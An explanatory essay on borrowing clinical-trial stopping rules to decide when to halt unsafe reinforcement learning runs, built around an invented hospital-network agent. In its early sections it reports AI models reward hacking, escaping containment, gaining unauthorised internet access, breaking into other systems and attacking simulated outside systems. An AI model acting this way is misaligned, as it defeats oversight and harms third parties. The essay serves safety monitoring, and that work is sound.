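# Stopping rules from clinical trials for halting unsafe reinforcement learning

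## Why repeated checks for harm need a rule

A stopping rule is a condition, written down before a study begins, under which researchers will end the study early. Clinical trials use such rules because a new treatment may injure patients, and evidence of injury arrives gradually during the trial. Reinforcement learning (RL) raises a similar problem. In RL, a computer system learns by trial and error, changing its behaviour to earn more reward. Some of its errors may do harm, so someone has to decide how much harm, on how much evidence, justifies halting it. No published study appears to apply alpha spending, a standard clinical method for planning repeated checks, to halting a training run. The case for borrowing from trials therefore relies on related precedents and calculation.

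AI companies made several decisions of this kind in 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused RL training on its latest models for two weeks, after its agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had paused its higher-risk RL environments, the settings in which a model practises tasks, for several weeks. OpenAI halted training again in September, after a research model gained internet access it should not have had. It would resume "only when we are confident" of additional safeguards, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). Training restarted on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training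 after security overhaul* (2026).

By the companies' accounts, these decisions were judgements, and none was based on a rate of harm chosen beforehand. Judgement may be the right way to respond to a single break-in, because one is enough to object to. Statistics become useful when the harm consists of smaller incidents, some of them unavoidable, and someone has to decide whether there are more than there should be.

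### Learning systems and clinical trials

*An Emulation Anchored Digital Twin Testbed for Cyberattack and Defense Analysis* (2026) describes an RL agent that learns to defend a replica of a hospital's computer network. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, such as "when logins from one address keep failing, block that address". Training changes the policy. At first the agent mostly explores, trying actions to find out what they do, and over time it relies more on what has worked.

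An episode is one complete attempt at the task. In the hospital network, each episode begins with a new attack and ends when the attack ends or the agent reaches its step limit. The agent earns +1 if two sensitive machines have had no failed logins in the last five seconds, and −1 if those machines count as under attack. This reward can miss harm, since an agent that cut every connection to the two machines might score very well while locking out hospital staff. Some RL environments therefore record a separate number for unsafe behaviour, called the cost. As an invented example, the cost here could be 1 for any episode in which a nurse loses access to patient records.

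A randomized trial assigns people to groups by chance, so that on average the groups differ only in the treatment they get. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes a Brazilian trial in stroke patients. Both arms received standard care, and patients in the treatment arm also had the clot mechanically removed. An interim look is an analysis of the data made while a trial is still running. The investigators planned three, when 25%, 50% and 75% of patients had completed 90 days of follow-up.

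The null hypothesis is the claim that a test is designed to reject. In the stroke trial, it was that removing the clot makes no difference to disability. For a halting rule, it is that harm lies within the tolerated level, say one episode in 100. A false alarm, which statisticians call a type I error, is a call to stop when the null hypothesis is true. For example, the rule might halt an agent that does harm in only one episode in 200 because it happened to do more harm than usual that week. Alpha is the highest probability of a false alarm that the designers will accept across all checks combined. With alpha at 5%, at most one acceptable run in twenty ends by mistake. Power is the probability that the rule calls for a stop when harm exceeds the tolerated level by a stated amount. A rule with 80% power against a harm rate of three in 100 would stop four out of five systems with that rate.

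In *Decisions About Early Termination*, Morain, O'Rourke and colleagues list futility, safety and efficacy as the three general reasons trials end early. They say a trial stops for safety when the harms of a treatment clearly outweigh its potential benefits. The reporting guideline *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* describes a safety check as a search for more harm in the treated group than in the other group. A training run usually has no second group, so somebody has to choose a tolerated level of harm to use in place of the control arm.

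### What repeated looks do to a 5% test

An ordinary 5% test assumes that the data are analyzed only once. If the null hypothesis is true, that analysis has a one in twenty chance of producing a "significant" result. Testing repeatedly as data accumulate, and stopping at the first significant result, raises the chance of a false positive above 5% because each test is another opportunity for one.

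Ciolino and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated trial of a treatment that does nothing, where patients in both arms have a 30% chance of success. A plain 5% test would have ended the trial a fifth of the way through with a false finding of an effect. The difference was also significant about two fifths of the way through, when one arm had 29 successes among 143 participants and the other had 45 among 143, giving a p-value of 0.042. (The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the treatment has no effect.) At the end the gap was again 16 participants, but because the arms were larger, it was only 4.5 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.212. One simulated trial can't show how often this happens, but it shows how unstable an early comparison can be.

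The frequency follows from the way successive looks overlap. Suppose the data arrive in equal batches, and let $Z_j$ be the standardized result of batch $j$ alone, which under the null hypothesis varies around zero with a standard deviation of one. The test at look $k$ uses everything gathered so far. A set of statistics teaching notes, *Early Stopping*, gives the resulting statistic as

$$Z^*_k = \frac{Z_1 + Z_2 + \dots + Z_k}{\sqrt{k}},$$

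and the correlation between look $j$ and a later look $k$ as $\sqrt{j/k}$. The 5% test calls for a stop whenever $Z^*_k$ lies beyond 1.96 in either direction. If the looks shared no data, the probability of at least one false alarm in $k$ looks would be $1 - 0.95^k$, or 23% for five looks. They do share data, though. The fourth and fifth looks have a correlation of 0.89, so the fifth brings in rather little fresh chance, and the true figure for five looks is 14%.

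The table below compares the true figures with those calculated for looks that share no data. The true figures come from *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, except the one for ten looks, which originated in a two-page 1974 note by the statistician Klim McPherson. Gluud and Thorlund (2025) recount the note's history in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

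| Looks at the 5% level | Probability of a false alarm | If looks shared no data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| no limit | 100% | 100% |

These figures are for two-sided tests, which check for a difference in either direction. A test for excess harm alone is one-sided, so its exact figures differ, but they rise in the same way.

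The bottom rows matter most for RL because a computer can run a test after every episode for as long as training lasts, whereas the people who oversee a trial may analyse its data only a handful of times. Software companies had this problem when they began comparing versions of a website on live visitors. Miller, in *How Not To Run an A/B Test*, mentions a testing framework that included code to end an experiment automatically at the first significant result, and calls the practice "a statistical abomination". By his figures, checking the results ten times raises a nominal 1% false-positive rate to 5%.

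McPherson's remedy was to use a stricter threshold at each look. For ten looks, he calculated that testing at the 1.07% level each time brings the overall false-alarm probability back to 5%. Dividing 5% by ten would give 0.5%, which is stricter than necessary because the looks share data. He also wanted the trial's protocol to state the number and timing of the looks in advance, because the right threshold depends on them. Later methods, such as alpha spending, divide alpha among the looks more flexibly.

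A needless halt in a training run wastes time and computing power, but a developer who fears grave harm might gladly accept a one-in-three chance of one. That would justify a high alpha, the accepted chance of a false alarm, but not unplanned checks, which leave alpha unknown. False alarms can also do more than delay training, because people have to judge each alarm and may learn to dismiss them too easily. Anthropic found that its reviewers had in some cases dismissed flagged RL environments as false positives when the flaws were real, so those environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company does not attribute the mistakes to too many alarms, but it responded by tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and seeking more precise monitoring.

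### Why not wait for the end

Checking the data only once, at the end of a trial, would avoid the problem caused by repeated checks, but in medicine it raises an ethical objection. According to *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, the evidence may establish which treatment is better long before the planned end, and some patients would keep receiving the worse one until then.

The Brazilian stroke trial had its first interim analysis when 174 of a planned 690 patients had completed follow-up. The p-value was 0.004, well below the limit of 0.0125 that the investigators had set for that analysis, so they stopped enrolling. By then 221 patients had entered the trial. Continuing to full enrolment would have added another 469, and roughly 235 of them would have gone without a procedure that the interim results already supported. This trial stopped because the treatment worked. When a treatment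 is harmful, a delay in stopping harms the patients who receive it.

In RL, delay has a further drawback because the system keeps learning from whatever it is doing. Anthropic describes a training run in February 2026 in which a model showed signs of reward hacking (earning rewards without completing the assigned task). For example, it had begun addressing notes to a "reviewer" on tasks where no one had mentioned one. The company went back to a copy of the model saved before the behaviour appeared, changed the environments and resumed, losing three days of training. In an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it had not detected a tendency to reward hack until late in training.

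In another Anthropic experiment, a model was trained on 80 real RL environments that allowed cheating, then placed in simulated security scenarios. It tended to break out of its simulated enclosure and attack simulated outside systems. The same model had misbehaved less before this training. Because the experiment deliberately used the worst environments, it provides little evidence about how often ordinary training would produce this behavior. It does suggest that waiting until a final inspection to look for such problems is risky.

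### Limiting false alarms and limiting harm

Alpha is the probability of stopping a system that should have continued, and alpha spending divides that probability among the looks. Neither limits the number of people hurt, so "alpha = 5%" does not mean that the rule allows only a little harm.

Suppose a developer tolerates harm in one episode in 100 and plans 100,000 episodes. A system that causes harm at exactly that rate will do so about 1,000 times. Under a stopping rule with an alpha of 5%, it will most likely finish the run without triggering an alarm, which is how the rule is designed to work. If the true rate is higher, the number of harms before an alarm depends on the rule's power and how early the checks come, not on alpha alone.

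A harm budget is a fixed cap on the total harm a run may cause. With a budget of 50, the run stops at the fiftieth harmful episode, whatever the rate. A budget will eventually stop an acceptable system too. At one harm in 100 episodes, the fiftieth arrives after about 5,000 episodes, a twentieth of the way through the planned run. This is probably a fault if the harm is lost working time, but it may be exactly what the developer wants if the harm is injury. A rule can also combine a statistical test, to detect an excessive rate early, with a budget, to end the run if the test is too slow.

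### The parts of a halting rule

Machine learning already has a procedure called "early stopping". Developers keep some data out of training, measure the system's errors on those data as training proceeds, and stop when the errors no longer fall, because further training tends to make the system fit accidents of its training data (overfitting). This procedure does not measure harm, so a system could pass the check while doing harm in every episode.

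A rule for halting on harm needs five parts: a unit for counting, a measure of harm, a tolerated level, a boundary for the count or test statistic, and an action to take when the boundary is reached. The table shows these parts for the invented hospital example and for the procedure that OpenAI described in August 2026 for its most serious security alerts.

| Part | Hospital network agent (invented) | OpenAI's alert procedure |
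|---|---|---|
| Unit | One episode | A stretch of monitored activity |
| Harm measure | A nurse loses access to records | A likely violation of a critical security boundary |
| Tolerated level | One episode in 100 | No stated allowance |
| Boundary | A number of harmful episodes, set beforehand for each look | One alert that staff cannot conclusively dismiss within 30 minutes |
| Action | Suspend training and restore an earlier copy | Staff are to pause the activity |

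OpenAI's procedure stops the activity after a single alert unless staff can show that the alert was false, so it neither uses nor needs sampling theory. The hospital rule has to allow for some harm, so it needs a boundary that accounts for chance and the number of checks.

Either kind of rule works only if the run stops when the rule is triggered. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the research model got out of its restricted environment in September. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

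## Alpha spending over scheduled looks

McPherson corrected for repeated looks by testing at the same strict level every time. Later methods can use a stricter level at some looks than at others. All of them depend on how the result at each look relates to earlier results.

### How the test statistic changes between looks

Suppose the developers of the invented hospital agent, with its tolerated rate of one harmful episode in 100, plan 100,000 episodes and look at the data after every 20,000. Let $S_k$ be the number of harmful episodes up to look $k$, minus the number expected at the tolerated rate. If the first 20,000 episodes include 230 harmful ones, where the tolerated rate would give 200, then $S_1$ is 30. Chance alone would make $S_1$ vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 14, so the standardized result is about 2.1. In general,

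$$Z_k = \frac{S_k}{\sqrt{I_k}},$$

where $I_k$ is the variance of $S_k$ under the null hypothesis. Statisticians call $I_k$ the information, because it grows as data accumulate. Here it grows by 198 with every 20,000 episodes.

Since $S_k$ is the sum of many small contributions, its values at the five looks are approximately jointly normal, meaning that each value, and any weighted sum of them, approximately follows a bell curve. When only a handful of harmful events are expected, the approximation is poor and designers need exact calculations.

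The values of $S_k$ also have independent increments. The change between two looks, $S_k - S_j$, comes entirely from the new episodes, so if episodes are independent of one another, it has no connection with $S_j$. SAS's *The SEQDESIGN Procedure*, part of a statistics program's manual, derives the correlation between looks from this fact. The covariance of $S_j$ with a later $S_k$ is simply the variance of $S_j$, because the new data add nothing to it. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

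$$\mathrm{Corr}(Z_j, Z_k) = \sqrt{I_j / I_k}.$$

For equal batches, this is the $\sqrt{j/k}$ given earlier.

Under the null hypothesis, then, the joint behaviour of all the looks depends only on how much information each one has. Designers can therefore work out the chance of a false alarm before they have any data. Kim and Tsiatis (2020), in *Independent increments in group sequential tests*, describe the calculation, which proceeds one look at a time. It starts with the bell curve for $S_1$ and cuts off the part beyond the first boundary, whose area is the probability of a false alarm at that look. The rest of the curve represents runs that continue. Adding the random variation of a new batch to it gives the curve for $S_2$, and the next boundary cuts that one in turn. If each batch contributes one unit of information and the test looks only for excess harm, the curve at look $k$ is

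$$f_k(s) = \int_{-\infty}^{b_{k-1}} f_{k-1}(u)\,\phi(s-u)\,du,$$

where $b_{k-1}$ is the previous boundary for $S$ and $\phi$ is the standard bell curve. Each step is an integral over one variable. Without independent increments, the calculation needs an integral over all the looks at once, and Kim and Tsiatis mention an early program for this that could handle at most seven.

Some test statistics lack independent increments. Tsiatis and Davidian (2025), in *Independent increments and group sequential tests*, give the example of a cancer trial that compares average survival up to a cut-off time. An early look may have to use a shorter cut-off because nobody has yet been in the trial long enough, so different looks estimate different quantities. The paper proves that a suitable weighted combination of the current and earlier statistics restores independent increments, provided that none of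 the statistics merely repeats the others. The weights depend on the correlations between looks, which the analyst must be able to estimate.

### Three boundaries for five looks

The table gives three standard sets of boundaries for $Z$, with five equally spaced looks and a two-sided alpha of 5%. The boundary for a single test would be 1.96.

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
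| 1 | 2.41 | 4.56 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 3.23 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.63 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 2.41 | 2.04 | 1.99 |

Pocock's boundary, like McPherson's, is the same at every look. It gives a trial a good chance of stopping early if the effect is large. But it also makes the final test stricter, so a final test statistic of 2.2 falls short even though it would be significant in a trial with no interim looks. To make up for this, the trial needs more participants.

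The O'Brien-Fleming boundary equals $2.04\sqrt{5/k}$ at look $k$, which is constant on the scale of $S$. In the hospital example, it is always about 64 harmful episodes above the expected number. After 20,000 episodes that is 32% more than expected, and after 100,000 it is 6% more. The boundary guards against stopping on unstable early results, and its final threshold is only slightly higher than an ordinary test's. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* (Dworkin, Evans and colleagues, 2020) attributes the boundary's wide use mainly to its early caution.

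The Haybittle-Peto boundary sets one very strict critical value for all the interim looks and a nearly ordinary one for the last. The exact values vary by version; DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, describe an interim value of 3.5 followed by the usual 1.96. The boundary is simple to explain and has little effect on the final analysis. Its drawback as a halting rule is that it stays strict late in the run. A version with an interim value of 3.00 still requires 3.00 at the fourth look, where O'Brien-Fleming requires 2.28.

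### From fixed schedules to spending functions

These boundaries assume a fixed number of looks, with equal amounts of new information between them. Committees don't always keep to this schedule. The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial gave 3,837 heart attack patients either the drug propranolol or a placebo. Its monitoring board planned seven looks and used O'Brien-Fleming boundaries. The test statistic came close to the boundary at the fifth look, and at the sixth it was 2.82 against a boundary of 2.23. After considerable discussion, the board ended the trial almost a year early because the drug was saving lives.

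DeMets and Lan recount the criticism that followed. The boundaries assumed equal numbers of deaths between meetings, but the board had met on calendar dates, so the numbers were unequal. It was also unclear what boundary the board should have used if it had wanted an extra meeting. Simulations suggested that the unequal spacing did little harm with O'Brien-Fleming boundaries, but Lan and DeMets wanted a method that did not need a fixed schedule.

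In 1982, Slud and Wei proposed giving each look its own share of alpha. Kim and Tsiatis point out that these shares were arbitrary. The shares could also lead a trial to miss the boundary at one look and cross it at the next, even though the new data point the other way. Lan and DeMets replaced the list of shares with a continuous function, $\alpha^*(t)$, which gives the total alpha a trial may spend by the time it has gathered a fraction $t$ of its planned information. The function starts at zero, never decreases, and reaches alpha at $t=1$.

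The method has four steps.

1. Before the trial, choose the function. For a one-sided test, the two best-known choices are
$$\alpha^*_{OF}(t) = 2\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{z_{\alpha/2}}{\sqrt{t}}\right)\right] \quad\text{and}\quad \alpha^*_{P}(t) = \alpha \ln\left[1+(e-1)t\right].$$
They approximate the O'Brien-Fleming and Pocock boundaries. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $z_{\alpha/2}$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha/2$.
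2. At each look, compute the information fraction, $t_k = I_k/I_{\max}$, where $I_{\max}$ is the total planned. When a trial compares averages, this is the number of patients measured divided by the number planned. In a survival trial it is roughly the number of deaths so far divided by the number expected by the end.
3. Subtract the alpha allowed up to the previous look from the alpha allowed up to this one. The difference is the alpha newly available.
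4. Find the boundary $c_k$ that uses up exactly this amount under the null hypothesis:
$$P(Z_1<c_1,\ \dots,\ Z_{k-1}<c_{k-1},\ Z_k\ge c_k) = \alpha^*(t_k)-\alpha^*(t_{k-1}).$$

The O'Brien-Fleming-type formula gives the probability that a continuous random walk starting at zero rises above a fixed level before time $t$. That level corresponds to the constant excess in the original boundary.

Software does the last step by trying values of $c_k$ until the probability is right. Simulation can also find $c_k$ when no convenient formula exists. In *Bayesian response adaptive randomization design with a composite endpoint*, Xu, Bandos and colleagues (2022) set the thresholds for an intensive-care trial design by simulating 10,000 datasets in which the treatment had no effect.

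### A worked example

The figures in this example are calculations for the invented hospital agent, not results from a real training run. The test is one-sided, with a total alpha of 0.05, and a single test at that level would need a $Z$ of 1.64. The information fraction is the share of the 100,000 planned episodes that the agent has completed. (Training runs often lack a fixed planned length, which makes this fraction hard to define.)

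| Information fraction | O'Brien-Fleming type: alpha spent | Newly available | Boundary for Z | Pocock type: alpha spent | Newly available | Boundary for Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 4.23 | 0.0148 | 0.0148 | 2.18 |
| 0.4 | 0.0019 | 0.0019 | 2.89 | 0.0262 | 0.0114 | 2.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.0114 | 0.0095 | 2.30 | 0.0354 | 0.0093 | 2.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.0284 | 0.0170 | 1.96 | 0.0432 | 0.0078 | 2.09 |
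| 1.0 | 0.0500 | 0.0216 | 1.74 | 0.0500 | 0.0068 | 2.07 |

The Pocock-type function allows a total alpha of 0.0262 by the second look. The first look used 0.0148, leaving 0.0114 for the second. A separate one-sided test at the 0.0114 level would need a $Z$ of 2.28, but the boundary is only 2.14 because some of the runs with a high result at the second look would already have stopped at the first, and the calculation does not count them twice.

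A count of harmful episodes is easier for the people running the system to use than $Z$, so the next table gives the smallest count that reaches each boundary.

| Episodes completed | Expected at the tolerated rate | O'Brien-Fleming type | Pocock type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 200 | 260 | 231 |
| 40,000 | 400 | 458 | 443 |
| 60,000 | 600 | 657 | 652 |
| 80,000 | 800 | 856 | 859 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,055 | 1,066 |

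If the agent's true harm rate is two in 100, the choice of boundary hardly matters, because there will have been about 400 harmful episodes by the first look and either boundary will stop the agent. The choice matters more when the excess is moderate. At a rate of 1.2 in 100, the agent has about a 73% chance of reaching the Pocock-type boundary at the first look and about a 10% chance of reaching the O'Brien-Fleming type. Each further batch of 20,000 episodes includes about 240 harmful ones, so choosing the O'Brien-Fleming type over the Pocock type adds, on average, about 150 harmful episodes before the second look.

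The advantage shifts to the O'Brien-Fleming-type rule later in the run. An agent that crosses no earlier boundary and reaches the end with 1,060 harmful episodes triggers that rule but not the Pocock type. A small excess of harmful episodes that takes the whole run to detect is easier to catch if most of the alpha is unspent at the final look.

Seefat, van der Maas and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* (2025), using data from a completed trial of two drug combinations for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The trial had found no significant difference between the combinations. Its original design needed 377 events (disease progression or death). With two interim looks, the O'Brien-Fleming design needed 393 events and the Pocock design needed 503. Only the Pocock design would have stopped the trial early, after 335 events,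 for futility, meaning that the trial was unlikely to show a benefit if it continued.

The Pocock design saved only 58 events compared with the O'Brien-Fleming design, and it would have needed 110 more if the trial had not stopped early. The comparison is also not quite like for like, because the Pocock design was larger and so had its second look later, after 335 events. The O'Brien-Fleming design had its second look at about 263 events and narrowly missed its futility boundary.

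Other functions fall between these two. One family, $\alpha t^\theta$, spends alpha at a steady rate when $\theta = 1$ and saves more of it for later as $\theta$ increases. A developer could choose $\theta$ by calculating, for several plausible harm rates, how many harms would occur before the rule triggered a stop.

### Why looks can move

Suppose the hospital team holds its second look after 45,000 episodes instead of 40,000 because the reviewers were on holiday. The O'Brien-Fleming-type function now allows a total alpha of 0.0035 by that look instead of 0.0019, and the boundary for $Z$ falls from 2.89 to 2.70. The first boundary does not change, and the team calculates later ones from the new spacing. The team can add or drop a look in the same way.

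The planned total information is needed only to decide how much alpha to spend at each look. The correlation between two looks depends on the ratio of the information at each, which is known by the time of the later look. DeMets and Lan note that a trial with an uncertain total can therefore base its spending on an estimated information fraction, or even on the share of calendar time elapsed, and still calculate the correlations from the observed information. But a team that has spent all its alpha by the planned end has none left for further looks if it then decides to double the length of the run.

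The timing of looks must not depend on the results. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* (Stallard, Todd and colleagues, 2020) states formally that the amount of information at each look has to be independent of the estimated effects. The boundary calculation treats each look as a fixed point in the random path of $Z$. Calling a look because harm seems to be rising makes the look more likely to fall on a chance peak, which raises the probability of a false alarm above what the calculation allows. Postponing a look because the count seems reassuring also makes the timing depend on the results.

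The damage this does depends on the function and on how determined the person is. DeMets and Lan report that more than doubling the frequency of looks after seeing a strong trend had very little effect on overall alpha with Pocock-type or O'Brien-Fleming-type functions. Other work they cite found that someone trying as hard as possible to abuse a spending function could double alpha. With the most common functions, though, even deliberate attempts to time the looks raised alpha no more than could reasonably happen by accident.

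These findings are reassuring about an occasional extra meeting, but less so about a live dashboard, where engineers can see every harmful episode as it happens and ask for a formal look at any time. A simple precaution is to schedule looks by time or episode count. A developer who wants to test after every episode needs a method designed for continuous checking.

FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), an international draft guideline, also accepts methods that let interim looks depart from their planned timing, for example to fit a committee's meetings. It still expects the sponsor to specify the number and timing of looks in advance and to justify them. DeMets and Lan suggest two early looks before half the information has been collected, to catch major problems or unexpected benefits, then two or three more at equal intervals. An automated count of harmful episodes could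 support many more looks, but the boundary at each would have to be somewhat stricter.

### Different boundaries for benefit and harm

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats would save lives. The drugs proved harmful, and the trial ended early, with less than 10% of the expected events. DeMets and Lan explain that the trial's spending function resembled O'Brien-Fleming but was less conservative at the start. In the one-sided example above, stopping at a first look with 10% of the information would require a $Z$ of about 6.1 under the O'Brien-Fleming-type function but only 2.4 under the Pocock type.

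Caution at early looks makes sense when the claim is that a treatment works. A trial that stops early for benefit leaves less information about side effects and particular patient groups, and the E20 draft says that this often limits how early an efficacy look should come. The result also has to persuade doctors and regulators who were not involved. Such caution is harder to justify when the evidence is of harm. Dworkin and colleagues point out that a placebo-controlled trial can stop for futility well before it has proved that the treatment is worse; lack of benefit is reason enough to stop giving it to patients.

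Stallard and colleagues compared the Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming boundaries with Bayesian rules, which start from a prior belief about the effect and stop when the updated probability of an effect passes a fixed threshold. Pocock's boundary matches a rule with no particular prior belief, while O'Brien-Fleming matches one with a very strong prior belief that the treatment is no better than the standard. In a test for excess harm, the equivalent is a very strong belief that the system is safe. A developer may have good grounds for that belief after extensive testing, but it's a strange starting point for a new system whose safety is the question.

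Trials can therefore use asymmetric boundaries, with a strict one for benefit and a more sensitive one for harm. For example, a trial might use an O'Brien-Fleming-type function with an alpha of 0.025 for benefit and a Pocock-type function with an alpha of 0.05 for harm. At a first look with 20% of the information, it would stop for benefit only if $Z$ reached 4.88, but for harm if $Z$ fell to −2.18. An RL developer could similarly halt a system on much weaker early evidence than they would require to declare it safe enough to run with less supervision.

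Formal boundaries cover only part of safety monitoring. Dworkin and colleagues say it is hard to write rules for every adverse event that might occur, so the monitoring committee has to weigh an event's severity against the treatment's possible benefits. Some trials also report serious events to the committee within 24 hours instead of waiting for the next look. The Coronary Drug Project, an early heart disease trial, stopped treatments because of their side effects even though there was no significant difference in its primary outcome.

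Any early stopping rule also tends to inflate the estimated rate of harm, because a run is more likely to stop when chance has pushed the count up. In the hospital example with a true rate of 1.2 in 100, runs that reach the O'Brien-Fleming-type boundary at the first look have an average observed rate of about 1.33 in 100. The decision to halt may still be right, but the developer should not use the unadjusted rate to judge how much a later fix has helped. The E20 draft calls for estimates that adjust for the possibility of early stopping.

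### Binding and non-binding boundaries

A boundary is binding if the error calculation assumes that the trial will always stop on reaching it, and non-binding if the calculation remains valid when the trial continues. The distinction arises mainly for futility boundaries. Some trials of an ineffective treatment begin badly and then, by chance, recover enough to cross the boundary for benefit. If a futility boundary always ends such trials early, they can't become false positives, so the designers can lower the benefit boundary slightly. But if a committee then overrules the futility boundary, these trials can again become false positives, and alpha is no longer controlled.

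With a non-binding futility boundary, the designers calculate the benefit boundary as though the futility boundary did not exist, so a committee can overrule the futility boundary without raising the false-positive rate. The E20 draft generally recommends non-binding boundaries because a futility decision may have to account for safety or other results. Ciolino and colleagues describe a trial of intensive glucose control in stroke patients that had non-binding futility boundaries and four planned interim looks. It stopped at the fourth, after enrolling 1,151 of 1,400 patients, with almost identical rates of good outcomes in the two groups.

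A boundary for excess harm works differently, because alpha limits the probability of crossing it by chance. DeMets and Lan observe that if a committee continues after such a crossing, the probability of a type I error goes down. They also describe a way to recover the unused alpha by treating the earlier boundaries as infinitely high and recalculating the remaining ones. For a halting rule, this means that people can overrule an alarm without causing more false stops. Doing so reduces power, however, since some of the alarms they overrule will be real, and the harm will continue until a later look stops the run.

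## Stopping rules for counts of toxic events

Many early trials of a new treatment, like most RL training runs, have no control group. Researchers instead compare the rate of a serious side effect, which they call a toxicity, with the highest rate they are willing to accept. These trials are small. One may enrol 30 patients and expect four or five toxicities, which is too few for the bell-curve approximation behind the boundaries used in large trials. Researchers may also want to check the results after every patient instead of at a few scheduled meetings.

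Let $p$ be the true toxicity rate, $p_0$ the tolerated rate, $N$ the planned number of patients, and $X_n$ the number of toxicities among the first $n$. The null hypothesis is that $p$ is no higher than $p_0$. A stopping rule is a boundary $b(n)$, and the trial stops as soon as $X_n$ reaches $b(n)$. The common rules differ mainly in how easily they stop a trial near its start compared with near its end.

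### How the boundaries differ

The Wang-Tsiatis family includes the Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming boundaries in a single formula. Martens, Lian and Logan (2025), in *TITE-Safety*, give the version for one group:

$$b(n) = n p_0 + c\,\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}\; n^{\Delta} N^{0.5-\Delta}.$$

The first term is the number of toxicities expected at the tolerated rate, and the second is the margin above it. The critical value $c$ sets the overall chance of a false alarm, and $\Delta$ sets the boundary's shape. When $\Delta$ is 0.5, the margin grows with the square root of $n$, as the chance variation in the count does, which gives Pocock's boundary. When $\Delta$ is 0, the margin is constant, as in the O'Brien-Fleming boundary. A value such as 0.25 gives a boundary between the two.

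The Bayesian beta-binomial rule expresses the prior belief about the toxicity rate, or prior for short, as a beta distribution, Beta($a$, $b$). This carries as much information as $a+b$ earlier patients, $a$ of whom had a toxicity. After $x$ toxicities in $n$ patients, the updated distribution, called the posterior, is Beta($a+x$, $b+n-x$). In the standard form that *Toxicity Monitoring Rule for a Two-Cohort Phase II Clinical Trial* (2026) describes, the trial stops when the posterior probability of an excessive rate reaches a threshold:

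$$P(p > p_0 \mid x, n) \ge c_B.$$

A strong prior can outweigh the data in a small trial. Thall (2025), in *Practical Bayesian Guidelines for Small Randomized Oncology Trials*, imagines an investigator so sure of an 80% response rate that the prior is Beta(80, 20), equivalent to data from 100 patients. If none of the 20 patients in the trial responds, the posterior mean response rate is still 67%. An equally confident prior about safety would make the posterior just as slow to reflect harm. Statisticians can compensate by lowering $c_B$ until the rule has the false-alarm probability they want. The prior then mainly affects the shape of the boundary. A strong prior centred on $p_0$ makes early stops harder and late ones easier. When there is no relevant experience, Martens and colleagues suggest a prior centred on $p_0$ and equivalent to data from one to three patients.

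The tolerated rate may be uncertain if it comes from patients who received an older treatment. *Safety Monitoring in Clinical Trials* (Yao, Zhu and colleagues, 2013) describes a method by Thall and Simon that gives the standard treatment's toxicity rate its own probability distribution, then calculates the probability that the new treatment's rate is higher. This would suit an AI developer who wants a new agent to be no more harmful than its predecessor but has only a limited record of the predecessor's incidents. It's unnecessary for a developer who has set a fixed limit, such as one harmful episode in 100.

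The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) compares the tolerated rate with a specific higher rate, $p_1$, that would be unacceptable. After each patient, it updates the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better $p_1$ explains the data than $p_0$ does:

$$r_n = X_n \log\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (n - X_n)\log\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}.$$

Each toxicity raises $r_n$, and each patient without one lowers it slightly. The original test, by the statistician Abraham Wald, allowed a trial to stop early for either harm or safety and set no maximum size. Goldman's truncated version ends at $N$ patients and stops early only for harm, because monitoring for harm should continue even when early results are good.

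The truncated SPRT and O'Brien-Fleming boundaries are both straight lines when plotted against the number of patients. The O'Brien-Fleming line rises by $p_0$ toxicities per patient. The SPRT line starts lower and rises faster, at a rate between $p_0$ and $p_1$, so it is more likely to stop a trial after an early cluster of toxicities but requires more toxicities to stop one later. This pattern is stronger when $p_1$ is larger.

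Suppose the developers of the invented hospital agent tolerate one harmful episode in 100 and set $p_1$ at two in 100. Each harmful episode then adds 0.693 to $r_n$, and each harmless one subtracts 0.010. Stopping when $r_n$ reaches 3 keeps alpha just below 5%, however often the developers check. This property also makes likelihood ratios useful as e-processes. If the true rate is two in 100, the rule stops the agent after roughly 800 episodes on average, about 16 of them harmful. The earlier schedule of five looks would first check at episode 20,000, after about 400 harmful episodes.

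At a true rate of 1.2 in 100, though, $r_n$ drifts downwards, because the data fit a rate of one in 100 better than a rate of two in 100. The test will probably never stop the agent, even though the agent causes harm 20% more often than the developer tolerates. Only when the true rate is above about 1.44 in 100 does $r_n$ drift upwards. Martens and Logan (2024), in *Statistical rules for safety monitoring in clinical trials*, also found the truncated SPRT sensitive to the choice of $p_1$. A "maximized" SPRT avoids having to choose $p_1$ by using whichever excess rate fits the data best, but in their comparison it generally led to more toxicities, lower power or both.

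### Setting the critical value

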